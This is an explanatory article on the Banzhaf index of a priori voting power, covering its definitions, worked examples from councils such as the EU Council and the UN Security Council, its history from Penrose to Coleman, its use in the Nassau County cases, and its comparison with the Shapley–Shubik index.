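# The Banzhaf value: from the voting power index to a general measure of contribution

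## How does the Banzhaf index measure a voter's power?

The Banzhaf index measures how much influence a voting rule gives each voter. A voter's index is the share of all possible "yes" and "no" splits among the other voters in which that voter's own vote decides the result. The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965. Researchers have since applied it to bodies including the Council of the European Union, the US Electoral College and the UN Security Council. The same averaging also works when a group produces something other than a yes or a no, such as a sum of money or the accuracy of a machine-learning model, and this more general form is called the Banzhaf value.

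Vote shares are a poor guide to influence. In the survey chapter *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and pass proposals by simple majority. No member has a majority alone, but any two have one together, since even the two with the fewest votes hold 52 per cent. Each member can therefore pass a proposal with the support of either of the others, so all three have equal power, even though the first has more than three times the votes of the third.

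The index measures only what researchers call *a priori* voting power, the part of a member's influence that comes from the rule alone. Influence on any actual vote also depends on who wants what, who owes whom a favour and who argues well. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, a formal equality that does not make people equally successful.

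### Coalitions, rules and weights

The definitions come from game theory, so voters are "players" and a voting rule is a "game". Let N be the set of all n players. A coalition is any subset of N, including the empty set ∅ and N itself. If A and C vote yes and everyone else votes no, then AC is the coalition for that vote, even if A and C never agreed to vote together. Felsenthal and Machover find this usage so confusing that they avoid it.

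A characteristic function, v, gives each coalition a number. In voting, v(S) = 1 if a proposal passes when exactly the members of S support it, and v(S) = 0 if it fails. Coalitions with a value of 1 are winning and the rest are losing. In the council of three, call the members A, B and C in order of size. Then AB, AC, BC and ABC win, and ∅, A, B and C lose.

Some assignments of ones and zeros would make absurd rules. A simple game is one that meets these conditions:

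- The empty coalition loses, so nothing passes without support.
- The coalition of all players wins.
- Adding members never turns a win into a loss. This is monotonicity: v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever T contains everyone in S.

Many simple games are also weighted voting games, in which each player has a non-negative weight and a coalition wins if its weights add up to at least a positive quota. Such a game is written [quota; weights]. The council of three can be written as [50.1; 48, 37, 15], [50; 49, 48, 2] or [2; 1, 1, 1], since all of these have the same winning coalitions. The last version shows most clearly that the members are equal.

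A rule can be a weighted voting game even if nobody who drafted it thought of weights. The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and a resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. Abstentions matter a great deal in practice, but if we ignore them, the rule is the same as [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, …, 1], with ten ones. The five permanent members and four others have a total weight of 39, while everyone except one permanent member has only 38. *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* (Ley and Merkert, 2026) represents the same rule with a weight of 10 for each permanent member and a quota of 54. The rule gives no reason to prefer either 7 to 1 or 10 to 1 as a measure of the members' relative power.

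### From swings to a probability

The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by the difference the voter makes, rather than by the voter's weight. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not include i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins. In a simple game this is 1 if S loses without i and wins with i, and 0 otherwise. A coalition for which it is 1 is a swing for i. Other authors call a voter in that position pivotal, critical or decisive. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, base the index on the number of ways each voter can effect a swing.

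A voter with no swings is called a null player, or dummy. A null player can still have votes. Under the qualified majority rule that the European Economic Community used from 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, with a quota of twelve. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members voting yes had exactly eleven votes between them. This could never happen because each of them had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg was a null player.

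The Banzhaf measure turns the count of swings into a fraction. Each of the other n − 1 players is either in a coalition or out of it, so there are 2^(n−1) coalitions that i could join. The measure is the share of them that are swings:

Banzhaf measure of i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × the sum of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over all coalitions S without i

In the council of three, A can join four coalitions: ∅, B, C and BC. Joining B or C turns a loss into a win. Joining ∅ leaves A short of a majority, and BC already wins without A. A therefore has two swings out of four, so its measure is 1/2. The same count gives 1/2 for B and C.

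Because every coalition has the same weight in the sum, the measure is also the probability that i's vote decides the outcome when every division of the other voters into yes and no is equally likely. According to Napel, this assumption requires each voter to be as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, and to choose independently of the others.

Felsenthal and Machover work this out for Belgium under the 1958 rule. The six countries can vote in 64 ways, which form 32 pairs that differ only in Belgium's vote. Belgium's vote changes the result in six of these pairs. Belgium has two votes, so the others must have ten or eleven, which happens only when two of the three large countries and the Netherlands vote yes. There are three ways to choose the two large countries, and Luxembourg can vote either way, which gives the six pairs. Belgium's measure is therefore 6/32, or 3/16. The same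 count for France gives 10/32, or 5/16, so France had twice Belgium's votes but less than twice its power.

The index assumes that every division of the voters into yes and no is equally likely, as if each minister tossed a coin. This assumption isolates the effect of the voting rule and is not meant to describe how ministers actually vote. If we know nothing about what will come up for a vote or who will favor it, we have no reason to treat one division as more likely than another.

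### A council of five

Napel also gives a slightly larger example, [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], with voters A to E. The weights add up to 100, so the quota is a bare majority. The winning combinations that need every one of their members are AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE.

Each voter can join sixteen coalitions of the other four. A has 35 votes, so a coalition is a swing for A if it has 16 to 50 votes. For B, with 20 votes, the range is 31 to 50, and for each of the small voters it is 36 to 50. Checking every coalition for each voter gives this table.

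| Voter | Votes | Swings (coalitions of the others) | Number | Banzhaf measure | Normalised index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | B, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE, BCD, BCE, BDE, CDE | 11 | 11/16 | 11/25 |
| B | 20 | A, AC, AD, AE, CDE | 5 | 5/16 | 5/25 |
| C | 15 | AD, AE, BDE | 3 | 3/16 | 3/25 |
| D | 15 | AC, AE, BCE | 3 | 3/16 | 3/25 |
| E | 15 | AC, AD, BCD | 3 | 3/16 | 3/25 |

A has 1.75 times as many votes as B but 2.2 times as many swings, and B has a third more votes than C but two-thirds more swings. The small voters have disproportionately few swings because each has a swing only when the others in a coalition have exactly 50 votes, one short of the 51 needed to win. This happens when the others are A and one small voter, or B and two small voters.

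The five measures add up to 25/16. They don't have to add up to 1, because they are probabilities of events that can happen together. For example, if A and B vote yes and the others vote no, the proposal passes with 55 votes and would fail if either of them switched, so both are decisive. If all five vote yes, no voter is decisive.

The normalised Banzhaf index expresses power as shares by dividing each voter's measure by the sum of all the measures. Here the shares are 11/25, 5/25, 3/25, 3/25 and 3/25, or 44, 20, 12, 12 and 12 per cent. According to Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, authors usually report the normalised version.

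Anyone who looks up a published figure should check which version it is, because names and formulas vary. Napel calls the measure the Penrose–Banzhaf index, and adds "absolute" where it might be confused with the normalised one. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, call it the "probabilistic" Penrose–Banzhaf index. Kovács and colleagues call it the Banzhaf value, and keep "Banzhaf index" for the normalised version. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) divides by 2^n instead of 2^(n−1), which halves every value, so A would have 11/32. All these versions give the same ratios between voters under a given rule, and the same normalised index.

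### What normalising loses

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, give a small example that compares a voter's power under two different rules. Under the rule [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the fourth voter is a null player, and the other three must agree for a proposal to pass. The first voter is decisive when the second and third both vote yes, whatever the fourth does. This happens in 2 of the 8 coalitions of the other voters, so the first voter's measure is 1/4. If the fourth voter is given a vote and the quota stays the same, the rule becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. Any three of the four can then pass a proposal, and the first voter is decisive when exactly two of the others vote yes. This happens in 3 of the 8 coalitions, so the measure rises to 3/8.

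So the first voter's chance of deciding the outcome has gone up by half, yet the normalised index has fallen from 1/3 to 1/4. The fourth voter's measure has risen from 0 to 3/8, and the sum of all the measures has doubled from 3/4 to 3/2, so the first voter's larger measure is now a smaller share of the total. Someone who saw only the normalised figures would wrongly think that the change had hurt the first voter.

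A change in the total can also completely hide a change in power. Suppose three voters with one vote each switch from unanimity to majority rule. By symmetry, each has a normalised index of 1/3 under both rules. But the measure rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so each voter is twice as likely to be decisive after the switch.

Comparing a voter's normalised index under different voting rules can make a loss of power look like a gain. Felsenthal and Machover tabulated the normalised index and the unnormalised Banzhaf measure for the Council of Ministers of the European Community, where national governments vote. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's normalised index rose from 0.041 to 0.046, but its Banzhaf measure fell from 0.0508 to 0.0498. All ten existing members lost some power, but Ireland and Denmark lost much less than the rest. The normalised index is safe for comparing voters under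 the same rule, but not for tracking one voter's power when the rule changes. Under the 1981 rule, for example, Greece had twice Ireland's power on either version. Felsenthal and Machover admit to having used the normalised index improperly in earlier work, and recall that Dubey and Shapley warned in 1979 that the normalisation is "not as innocent as it seems".

Kovács and colleagues compare the present EU of 27 members with a union of 33, after the Western Balkan countries join, and one of 36, after Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia join as well. They find that the smallest members gain power in the union of 33 and that every present member loses power in the union of 36. Their Banzhaf figures are normalised, so these are changes in each member's share of power. Only the Banzhaf measure shows whether Malta would be decisive more often in a union of 33 than it is today. A member's measure can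 rise when the union grows. Luxembourg's rose with the enlargements of 1973, 1981 and 1995, though Felsenthal and Machover attribute this mostly to blunders in the allocation of votes.

Because the measure is a probability, it can be compared between councils of different sizes. In an example from Kaczmarek and Rothe, the rule is [8; 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3], and a voter with two votes has 8 swings out of 32, a measure of 1/4. If a voter with three votes leaves and the quota stays at 8, the measure drops to 3/16. If another voter with two votes leaves instead, it stays at 1/4.

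Adding up either version across voters does not reliably give their combined power. Under the 1958 rule France, Germany and Belgium had measures of 5/16, 5/16 and 3/16, which add up to 13/16, or 0.8125. If the three agreed always to vote the same way, they would be a single voter with ten votes, whose measure Felsenthal and Machover calculate as 0.75. The separate measures assume that the three vote independently, which they would no longer do under such an agreement.

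### Rules without weights

The definitions of swing, measure and null player do not mention weights, so they also apply to voting rules that cannot be expressed with weights. Napel uses a six-player game to prove that such rules exist. The players form three pairs, AB, CD and EF, and a coalition wins if it contains at least one complete pair. The largest losing coalitions therefore have one member from each pair, such as ACE and BDF.

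Suppose that this game had weights and a quota q. AB and CDEF both win, so together they weigh at least 2q. ACE and BDF both lose, so together they weigh less than 2q. But each pair of coalitions contains each of the six players exactly once, so the two totals must be equal. This is a contradiction, so no such weights exist. Here two winning coalitions swap members and both become losing, which game theorists call a trade.

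The Banzhaf measure works without difficulty here. A is decisive when B is in the coalition and neither CD nor EF is complete. CD can be incomplete in three ways (C alone, D alone, neither), and so can EF, so A is decisive in 9 of the 32 coalitions of the other five players. By symmetry, every player has a measure of 9/32.

Several important real rules are of this kind, including the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution and the US federal legislative system, with its House, Senate, Vice-President and President. Each of these needs two weighted voting games, and a proposal has to win in both. In the Council of the EU, a proposal passes if at least 55 per cent of the member states support it and those states have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. It also passes, whatever the population figures, if no more than three states fail to support it. Kurz and Napel (2015), in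 *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, asked how many weighted games this rule needs if a coalition has to win in all of them. For the 28 members of the time, they could show only that the number lay between 7 and 13,368, and they challenged their colleagues to find it. Ley and Merkert showed in November 2026 that the number is exactly eight for the populations of 2014. They know of no higher number for a rule that a major political institution actually uses.

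The Banzhaf index depends only on which coalitions win. Kurz and Napel count 30,340,718 winning coalitions among the 268,435,456 possible in the union of 28. For the present 27 members, Kovács and colleagues leave out the provision about three states because it affects only 19 coalitions of 24 states. They calculate a normalised index of 12.21 per cent for Germany and 1.74 per cent for Malta. Germany's index is about seven times Malta's, while its population is about 150 times as large.

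## Who devised the index, and what did they mean by power?

Between 1946 and 1971, at least four people arrived at the Banzhaf measure or something that converts directly into it: Lionel Penrose, John Banzhaf, Douglas Rae and James Coleman. Each seems to have worked without knowing of the others.

The worry behind the index dates back at least to 1787. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to that year's US Constitutional Convention, feared that if each state's members voted as a bloc, the large states would have more power in the House of Representatives than their share of seats warranted. As Felsenthal and Machover reconstruct his rough method, he counted the smallest winning combinations to which each state belonged. They also calculated that with thirteen blocs of 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 votes and a quota of 33, the states' Banzhaf measures are almost exactly proportional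 to their seats, so Martin's fear was unfounded.

### Penrose: the chance of being on the winning side

Penrose asked how often a voter is on the winning side when everyone else votes at random. Even a voter with no influence agrees with the result half the time by luck, so in 1946 Penrose defined power as the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half.

This definition leads back to swings. Write r for the chance that the result matches voter i's own vote, and ψ for i's Banzhaf measure. Suppose that the other voters have already chosen. With probability ψ they form a swing for i, so i's vote settles the matter and the result is certain to match it. With probability 1 − ψ the result is already fixed, and i, who is equally likely to vote yes or no, matches it half the time. So

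r = ψ × 1 + (1 − ψ) × 1/2 = 1/2 + ψ/2

Felsenthal and Machover call this Penrose's identity. Voter A in the council of five, with a measure of 11/16, is on the winning side with probability 27/32. A null player has ψ = 0 and r = 1/2.

Penrose stated the identity without proof, as almost self-evident. Penrose's 1946 definition of power is r − 1/2, half the Banzhaf measure, which gives A 11/32. In a short book of 1952, Penrose doubled this to 2r − 1 without explaining the change. That is the Banzhaf measure, thirteen years before Banzhaf's first article. In the same book, Penrose defended the assumption of random voting by arguing that nobody can easily predict what an elected representative will decide, so voting is more random than it looks to the voter.

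Penrose was thinking about the newly founded United Nations, and proposed that each nation's power in a world assembly should grow with the square root of its electorate. Hopes for a world government faded with the Cold War, and Felsenthal and Machover suggest this may partly explain why nobody took up his work. The mainstream literature on voting power hardly mentioned Penrose until the late 1990s.

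### Banzhaf: from counting to probability

Banzhaf came to the subject through constitutional law. In 1962 and 1964 the US Supreme Court decided cases that required one person's vote to be worth as much as another's, as far as possible. Many local boards had members who represented towns of very different sizes, and giving those members different numbers of votes looked like an easy way to comply. In his 1965 article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, Banzhaf argued that this method did not meet the requirement.

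Banzhaf measured a legislator's power by the number of voting combinations in which the legislator could change the outcome by switching sides. He was mainly interested in ratios, so a legislator who could do this in twice as many combinations as another had twice the power. He insisted that the method made no assumption about how likely any combination was. But giving every combination the same weight needs some justification. If a few combinations made up nearly all real votes, a legislator who was decisive only in the others could have a high count but hardly any influence.

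Felsenthal and Machover trace how Banzhaf's reasoning developed through his articles. In 1966 he wrote that all combinations are "equally possible" *a priori*, so an objective measure must treat them alike. By 1968 he was calling them "equally likely and therefore equally significant", and he defined power as the fraction of all combinations in which a person can alter the result. This fraction equals the Banzhaf measure. Each swing accounts for two combinations, one with the voter saying yes and one with the voter saying no, so the fraction is twice the number of swings divided by 2^n.

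Banzhaf is also clearest about what the number leaves out in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), which separates inequalities built into a voting system from those that arise when people use it. The unequal allocation of electoral votes among the states is built in, while the helplessness of a Republican in a solidly Democratic state comes from how other citizens choose to vote. Banzhaf argues that the law should judge a system's fairness only by its built-in inequalities. He answers the complaint that close votes are rare by pointing out that engineers measure a rope's strength at its breaking point.

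The title refers to the US Electoral College. Banzhaf combined a state's chance of deciding the presidential election with a resident's chance of deciding the state, and found that a New Yorker had 3.312 times the voting power of a citizen elsewhere. Many people believed instead that the system favoured small states.

### The Nassau County board

The best-known example of the index is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York. In the textbook version the rule is [16; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1], where 16 is the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. The town of Hempstead has two supervisors with nine votes each, North Hempstead has seven votes, Oyster Bay three, and Glen Cove and Long Beach one each. Any two of the three largest members have at least 16 votes, while one of them with all three small members has at most 14. So a proposal passes exactly when at least two of the three largest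 support it, and the three small members can never change the outcome, though they hold a sixth of the votes.

There is some doubt about the 16. By another account, the county first allotted Hempstead 24 votes, which made a total of 36, and then cut it to half of that total, or 18. The supervisors could now cast only 30 votes between them, but the majority stayed at 19. This changes the example a good deal:

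| Member | Votes | Swings out of 32, majority of 16 | Swings out of 32, majority of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, first supervisor | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Hempstead, second supervisor | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| North Hempstead | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Oyster Bay | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Glen Cove | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long Beach | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a majority of 19, every member has some power, because Hempstead's two supervisors together are one vote short and any other member can supply it. The number of votes is still a poor guide to power, since Oyster Bay has as much power with three votes as North Hempstead has with seven.

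The court records fit a quota of 19 votes better than one of 16. Gibson (1970), in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, the decision of New York's highest court on the county's system, quotes a 1936 charter provision that barred any town's supervisors from casting more than half of the board's total vote. Eighteen votes out of 30 would be 60 per cent, which breaks the cap, but 18 out of 36 is exactly half, and 19 is a majority. A different allocation seems to follow the same pattern. *Weighted Voting*, a teaching text from Lumen Learning, gives Hempstead's supervisors 31 votes each, Oyster Bay 28, North Hempstead 21 and Long Beach 2. With Glen Cove the total is about 115, so Hempstead's 62 votes would be a clear majority. Yet Gibson writes that Hempstead's supervisors could not form a majority and puts their share at 49.6 per cent, which is 62 out of 125. If these were the weights before the court,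 the county's total included votes that nobody could cast. Gibson does not state the number of votes needed to pass a measure, so 19 remains an inference.

### Weighted voting in the courts

Five local residents brought and won the 1968 case against Nassau County, though popular accounts sometimes credit Banzhaf. The courts ruled for them because Hempstead, the largest town, had too little say, with 57.12 per cent of the county's people but less than half of its votes. This is nearly the opposite of the reason textbooks give.

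Banzhaf's influence on the law came through a different case, *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, in 1967. New York's highest court was considering weighted voting in Washington and Saratoga counties, and Banzhaf submitted a brief. The court adopted his standard, measuring a legislator's power by the ability to affect the passage of a measure by voting, not by the number of votes held. Spatt (1993), in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*, quotes the court's example of a legislator who represents 60 per cent of the people and casts 60 per cent of the votes, and so has all the power under simple majority rule. The court required counties that wanted weighted voting to provide computer analyses of it, and warned that such cases could drag judges into a "mathematical quagmire".

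In 1972 Nassau County's board adopted a local law that measured a supervisor's power by "the mathematical possibility of his casting a decisive vote" and required each town's percentage of power to approximate its percentage of the population. The percentage of power is the normalised Banzhaf index, and the voting weights were adjusted until these percentages roughly matched the population percentages. New York's highest court upheld the plan in 1973, the US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal the next year, and the law took effect in 1976.

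After the 1980 census the county adopted weights of 30, 28, 22, 15, 7 and 6 with a quota of 65. Neaher (1984), in *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board*, reports that Hempstead had 55.92 per cent of the people and 53.85 per cent of the power, while Glen Cove had 1.86 per cent of the people and 1.92 per cent of the power. These shares are close, but Long Beach, with only one more vote than Glen Cove, had three swings to Glen Cove's one.

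The figures also depended on Hempstead's two supervisors voting independently. According to Spatt, residents who sued in the 1990s argued that the two voted as a partisan bloc most if not all of the time. If they are counted as one voter with 58 votes, Hempstead is decisive in 14 of the 16 combinations of the other members, and its share of the power rises from 54 to 70 per cent. Hempstead and Glen Cove together have 64 votes, one short of the number needed, and Hempstead with any other member already has enough. Glen Cove therefore becomes a null player, with no power, under a plan that matched power to population almost perfectly when the two supervisors were counted separately.

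In 1983 a federal district judge, Jacob Mishler, upheld the county's 1982 plan because he found the towns' shares of voting power close enough to their shares of population for the Constitution. An appeals court let the result stand, but only because of the Supreme Court's earlier dismissal. The Supreme Court twice declined to adopt the index as a constitutional test. In *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), a challenge to Indiana's legislative districts, the Court called Banzhaf's position "a theoretical one" because it ignored party, race and past voting. In 1989 the Court considered New York City's Board of Estimate, on which the mayor and two other citywide officials had two votes each and the five borough presidents had one each, although the populations of Brooklyn and Staten Island differed enormously. The city defended the board with the Banzhaf index, which put the deviation from equality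 at 30.8 per cent on matters other than the budget. The Court instead compared populations per representative, which gave a deviation of 78 per cent, and struck the board down.

New York's highest court and the Supreme Court disagreed about what citizens are entitled to from a voting rule. In *Iannucci* the New York judges, like Banzhaf, treated theoretical power as the only proper criterion, because the rule does not create personal influence or party loyalty. In 1989 the Supreme Court objected that the calculation did not reflect how a legislature works day to day. But its own test, equal populations, does not reflect this either, and Justice White conceded that the test might be imperfect. The test's advantage is that a judge can apply it without deciding which combinations of votes are likely.

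This ended Nassau County's system. A later New York opinion, published by Leagle, notes that a court found the system violated the Equal Protection Clause, and dates the consequences to 1994. Weighted voting itself remained lawful. In 1995 the US District Court for the Northern District of New York, in *Roxbury Taxpayers v. Delaware County Bd. of Sup'rs*, rejected the argument that the 1989 ruling made every weighted plan unconstitutional.

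### Rae: agreeing with the outcome

In 1969 the American political scientist Rae unknowingly returned to Penrose's starting point. Rae took a typical committee member, called "Ego", and asked which voting rule makes it least likely that Ego supports a proposal that fails or opposes one that passes. Minimising that chance is the same as maximising r, the chance that the result matches Ego's vote. By Penrose's identity, r equals one half plus half the Banzhaf measure, so the two rank voters and rules in the same order. With three equal voters, r is 5/8 under unanimity and 3/4 under majority rule.

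One small difference is that Rae assumed some member of the committee always makes the proposal, so he left out the case in which everybody votes no. Under majority rule with three voters, Ego agrees with the result in 6 of the 8 possible divisions, or 5 of 7 without the unanimous no. The effect of this omission shrinks quickly as committees grow. Dubey and Shapley later described Rae's index as the Banzhaf index "in disguise".

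### Coleman: preventing action and initiating it

In 1971 Coleman, an American sociologist, distinguished a voter's power to block a proposal from the power to get one passed. A voter may have the first without the second, and the Banzhaf measure combines the two.

Coleman started with the power of the whole body to act, which is the share of all 2^n divisions in which a proposal passes. Call it P. The other two quantities belong to each voter. The *power to prevent action* is the chance that the voter is decisive, given that the proposal passes. The *power to initiate action* is the chance that the voter is decisive, given that it fails. Each swing matches one passing division, in which the voter says yes, and one failing division, in which the voter says no. So

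power to prevent action = number of swings / number of passing divisions = ψ / 2P

power to initiate action = number of swings / number of failing divisions = ψ / 2(1 − P)

In the council of five, [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], voter B has five swings. Of the 32 divisions, 13 pass and 19 fail, so P = 13/32. B's support is essential in five of the passing divisions (AB, ABC, ABD, ABE and BCDE), so B's power to prevent action is 5/13, or about 0.38. In five of the failing divisions (A, AC, AD, AE and CDE), B could have carried the proposal by joining, so B's power to initiate action is 5/19, or about 0.26. Blocking is easier than acting in this council because a tie of 50 votes to 50 counts as a defeat.

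The Banzhaf measure is the average of the two powers, weighted by how often proposals pass and fail. Here it is 13/32 × 5/13 + 19/32 × 5/19 = 10/32, or 5/16. Felsenthal and Machover are puzzled that Coleman never took this simple step.

The extra information matters most when a rule makes passing a proposal much harder or much easier than blocking it. If three voters must agree unanimously, each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4, a power to prevent action of 1 and a power to initiate action of 1/7. If any one of them can pass a proposal alone, the measure is still 1/4, but the power to prevent action is 1/7 and the power to initiate it is 1. The UN Security Council's rule is closer to unanimity. If we again ignore abstentions, a permanent member's power to prevent action is 1, and its power to initiate action is 848/31,920, or under 3 per cent.

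### Power as influence over the outcome

Penrose, Banzhaf, Rae and Coleman all treated power as a voter's ability to change the group's decision. Felsenthal and Machover, with co-authors, named this idea "I-power" in 1998, where the I stands for influence. They contrast it with power as a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide, which is how they interpret the index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954.

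Coleman defended the idea of power as influence by pointing to what committees do. A bill brings its own benefits and costs, often to people who opposed it or never voted, and the majority that passes it cannot divide these among its members as it likes. The usual question is whether the body will act at all. Influence also makes sense in a secret ballot, where voters cannot make binding deals about how to split the gains.

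Influence also has no fixed total for the voters to divide, since the sum of their measures changes with the voting rule. Yet by 1971 most researchers thought of power as a share. They noticed that Coleman's two measures give the same percentages as Banzhaf's once each is rescaled so that the voters' values add up to 1, and concluded that Coleman had merely repeated Banzhaf, even though the rescaling removes what Coleman had added.

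## How does it differ from the Shapley–Shubik index and other power indices?

The Shapley–Shubik index also counts swings, but gives some more weight than others. Shapley and Shubik imagined the voters declaring their support one after another. The voter whose support first brings the total up to the quota is pivotal. A voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal.

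The five voters in the council [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] can line up in 5! = 120 orders. In the order C, B, A, D, E, the running total goes 15, 35, 70, and A is pivotal because its votes bring the total past the quota of 51. A is pivotal in 54 of the orders, B in 24, and C, D and E in 14 each, so their Shapley–Shubik indices are 9/20, 1/5, 7/60, 7/60 and 7/60. These add up to 1 because every order has exactly one pivotal voter. The Banzhaf measures lack this property, called efficiency, and add up to 25/16 here.

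### Weighting swings by size

The same index can be worked out from coalitions. Suppose that i joins after a coalition S of s other voters. Those s voters can have arrived in s! orders, and the n − s − 1 voters still to come can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders. So

Shapley–Shubik index of i = the sum of [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over all coalitions S without i

The Shapley–Shubik index differs from the Banzhaf measure only in the weight it gives each marginal contribution. With five voters, it gives a swing by voter i a weight of 1/20 if i joins one or three others and 1/30 if i joins two. The Banzhaf measure gives every swing a weight of 1/16.

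| Voter | Swings with one other | With two others | With three others | Shapley–Shubik index | Normalised Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 4 | 9/20 (45%) | 11/25 (44%) |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/5 (20%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| C, D, E (each) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7/60 (11.7%) | 3/25 (12%) |

A's share is slightly larger on the Shapley–Shubik index than on the Banzhaf index, and C's is slightly smaller, because five of A's eleven swings have the higher weight but only one of C's three does.

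The Shapley–Shubik weights come from the voters' positions in the line. Voter i is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth, so each size of coalition ahead of i has a probability of 1/5. The six coalitions of two share that 1/5, which gives each a probability of 1/30. If the voters toss coins instead, an even split among the other four has a probability of 6/16, and a unanimous yes has only 1/16. Coleman saw no good reason for very small and very large coalitions to dominate a measure of a voter's ability to turn a loss into a win.

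The effect is much larger in the UN Security Council. If we again ignore abstentions, a non-permanent member has a swing only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine non-permanent members vote yes. This gives it 84 swings, compared with 848 for a permanent member. The ten non-permanent members together have 16.5 per cent of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index, but 1.9 per cent on the Shapley–Shubik index. All their swings occur when eight of the other fourteen members vote yes, which is close to an even split, where the Shapley–Shubik weight is lowest. A permanent member also has a swing when all fourteen others vote yes. That coalition has a weight of 1/15, about a third of the permanent member's index.

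### Straffin's two models of voting

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices both give a voter's probability of deciding the vote, under different assumptions about how voters make up their minds. In both cases, each voter supports a proposal with some probability between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely in advance.

Under the independence assumption, each voter's probability of voting yes is drawn separately. Averaged over the draws, each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. All divisions into yes and no voters are then equally likely, so a voter's chance of being decisive is the Banzhaf measure.

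Under the homogeneity assumption, a single draw gives one probability p that applies to everybody, as if each proposal had a certain general appeal. Consider B in the council of five. If the other four each say yes with probability p, B is decisive with probability

p(1 − p)³ + 3p²(1 − p)² + p³(1 − p)

where the terms correspond to B's swings with one, two and three others. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/20 + 3/30 + 1/20 = 1/5, the Shapley–Shubik index. Setting p to 1/2 gives 5/16, the Banzhaf measure. The shared p also accounts for the heavy weight on lopsided votes, because a proposal with very high or very low appeal produces a near-unanimous result.

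Felsenthal and Machover accept that this derivation makes the Shapley–Shubik index a measure of influence, but they deny that it is an *a priori* one, since the voters behave like "identical clones". A common p does add an assumption about how voters resemble one another that is not part of the voting rule. But complete independence is also a strong assumption if the question is how often a voter will actually be decisive.

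### A share of a prize

Shapley and Shubik derived their index as a special case of the Shapley value, not from either model. Shapley had proposed the value in 1953 for games in which players cooperate to produce something and then divide it. In voting, the prize is victory itself, and Shapley wrote that "the acquisition of power is the payoff". Felsenthal and Machover call a voter's expected share of this prize P-power, in contrast to influence, or I-power.

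The Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf measure give different answers when the rule changes for everyone at once. Machover's *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* compares seven voters who decide by simple majority with seven who must be unanimous. Each voter's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/7 in both cases, as it must be if seven equal voters split a fixed prize. But each voter's Banzhaf measure is 5/16 under majority rule and only 1/64 under unanimity. Machover adds that a voter who expects to disagree with the rest would still prefer unanimity, and calls this "the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome".

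Some voting rules cannot sensibly be treated as contests for a prize. For example, a parliament may let a minority of its members set up an inquiry, so two separate groups can both "win". A measure of influence still works in this case, but two groups cannot each take the whole of the same prize.

The normalised Banzhaf index adds up to 1, which makes it look like a share of a prize too. Felsenthal and Machover misused it in this way in 1995, when they studied what happens when one voter takes over another's votes. Under [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] the first voter has a normalised index of 11/23, or 47.8 per cent. If that voter annexes one of the small voters, the rule becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1], and the index falls to 17/36, or 47.2 per cent. They thought it absurd that extra votes could reduce a voter's power, so they rejected the Banzhaf index and declared the Shapley–Shubik index the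 only reasonable one. By 1998 they had changed their minds. The first voter's Banzhaf measure rises from 33/64 to 34/64, while the voter's share of the total falls.

The same mistake appeared in a dispute over the Council of the EU when it had fifteen members. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, who opposed the use of power indices, quoted normalised figures for the Mediterranean governments that came to 0.322 if they voted separately and 0.247 if they voted as a bloc. They asked why these governments would form a bloc if it cost them power. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, recalculated with the unnormalised measure and got 0.355 for the bloc against a sum of 0.325 for the separate governments, though such sums are an unreliable guide to combined power. Governments dividing a fixed sum of money should refuse to merge if their combined share would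 fall, but governments that want to influence whether laws pass should look at the bloc's chance of being decisive.

The political theorist Brian Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index in 1980 as "a mere gimmick". He complained, among other things, that a coalition counts three times if any one of three members could make it lose by leaving, which would be a strange way to divide spoils. He then proposed a measure of "decisiveness", the amount by which a voter's success exceeds luck. For voters who are equally likely to say yes or no, this is half the Banzhaf measure, which is how Penrose had defined power in 1946.

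### Bargaining over what a proposal contains

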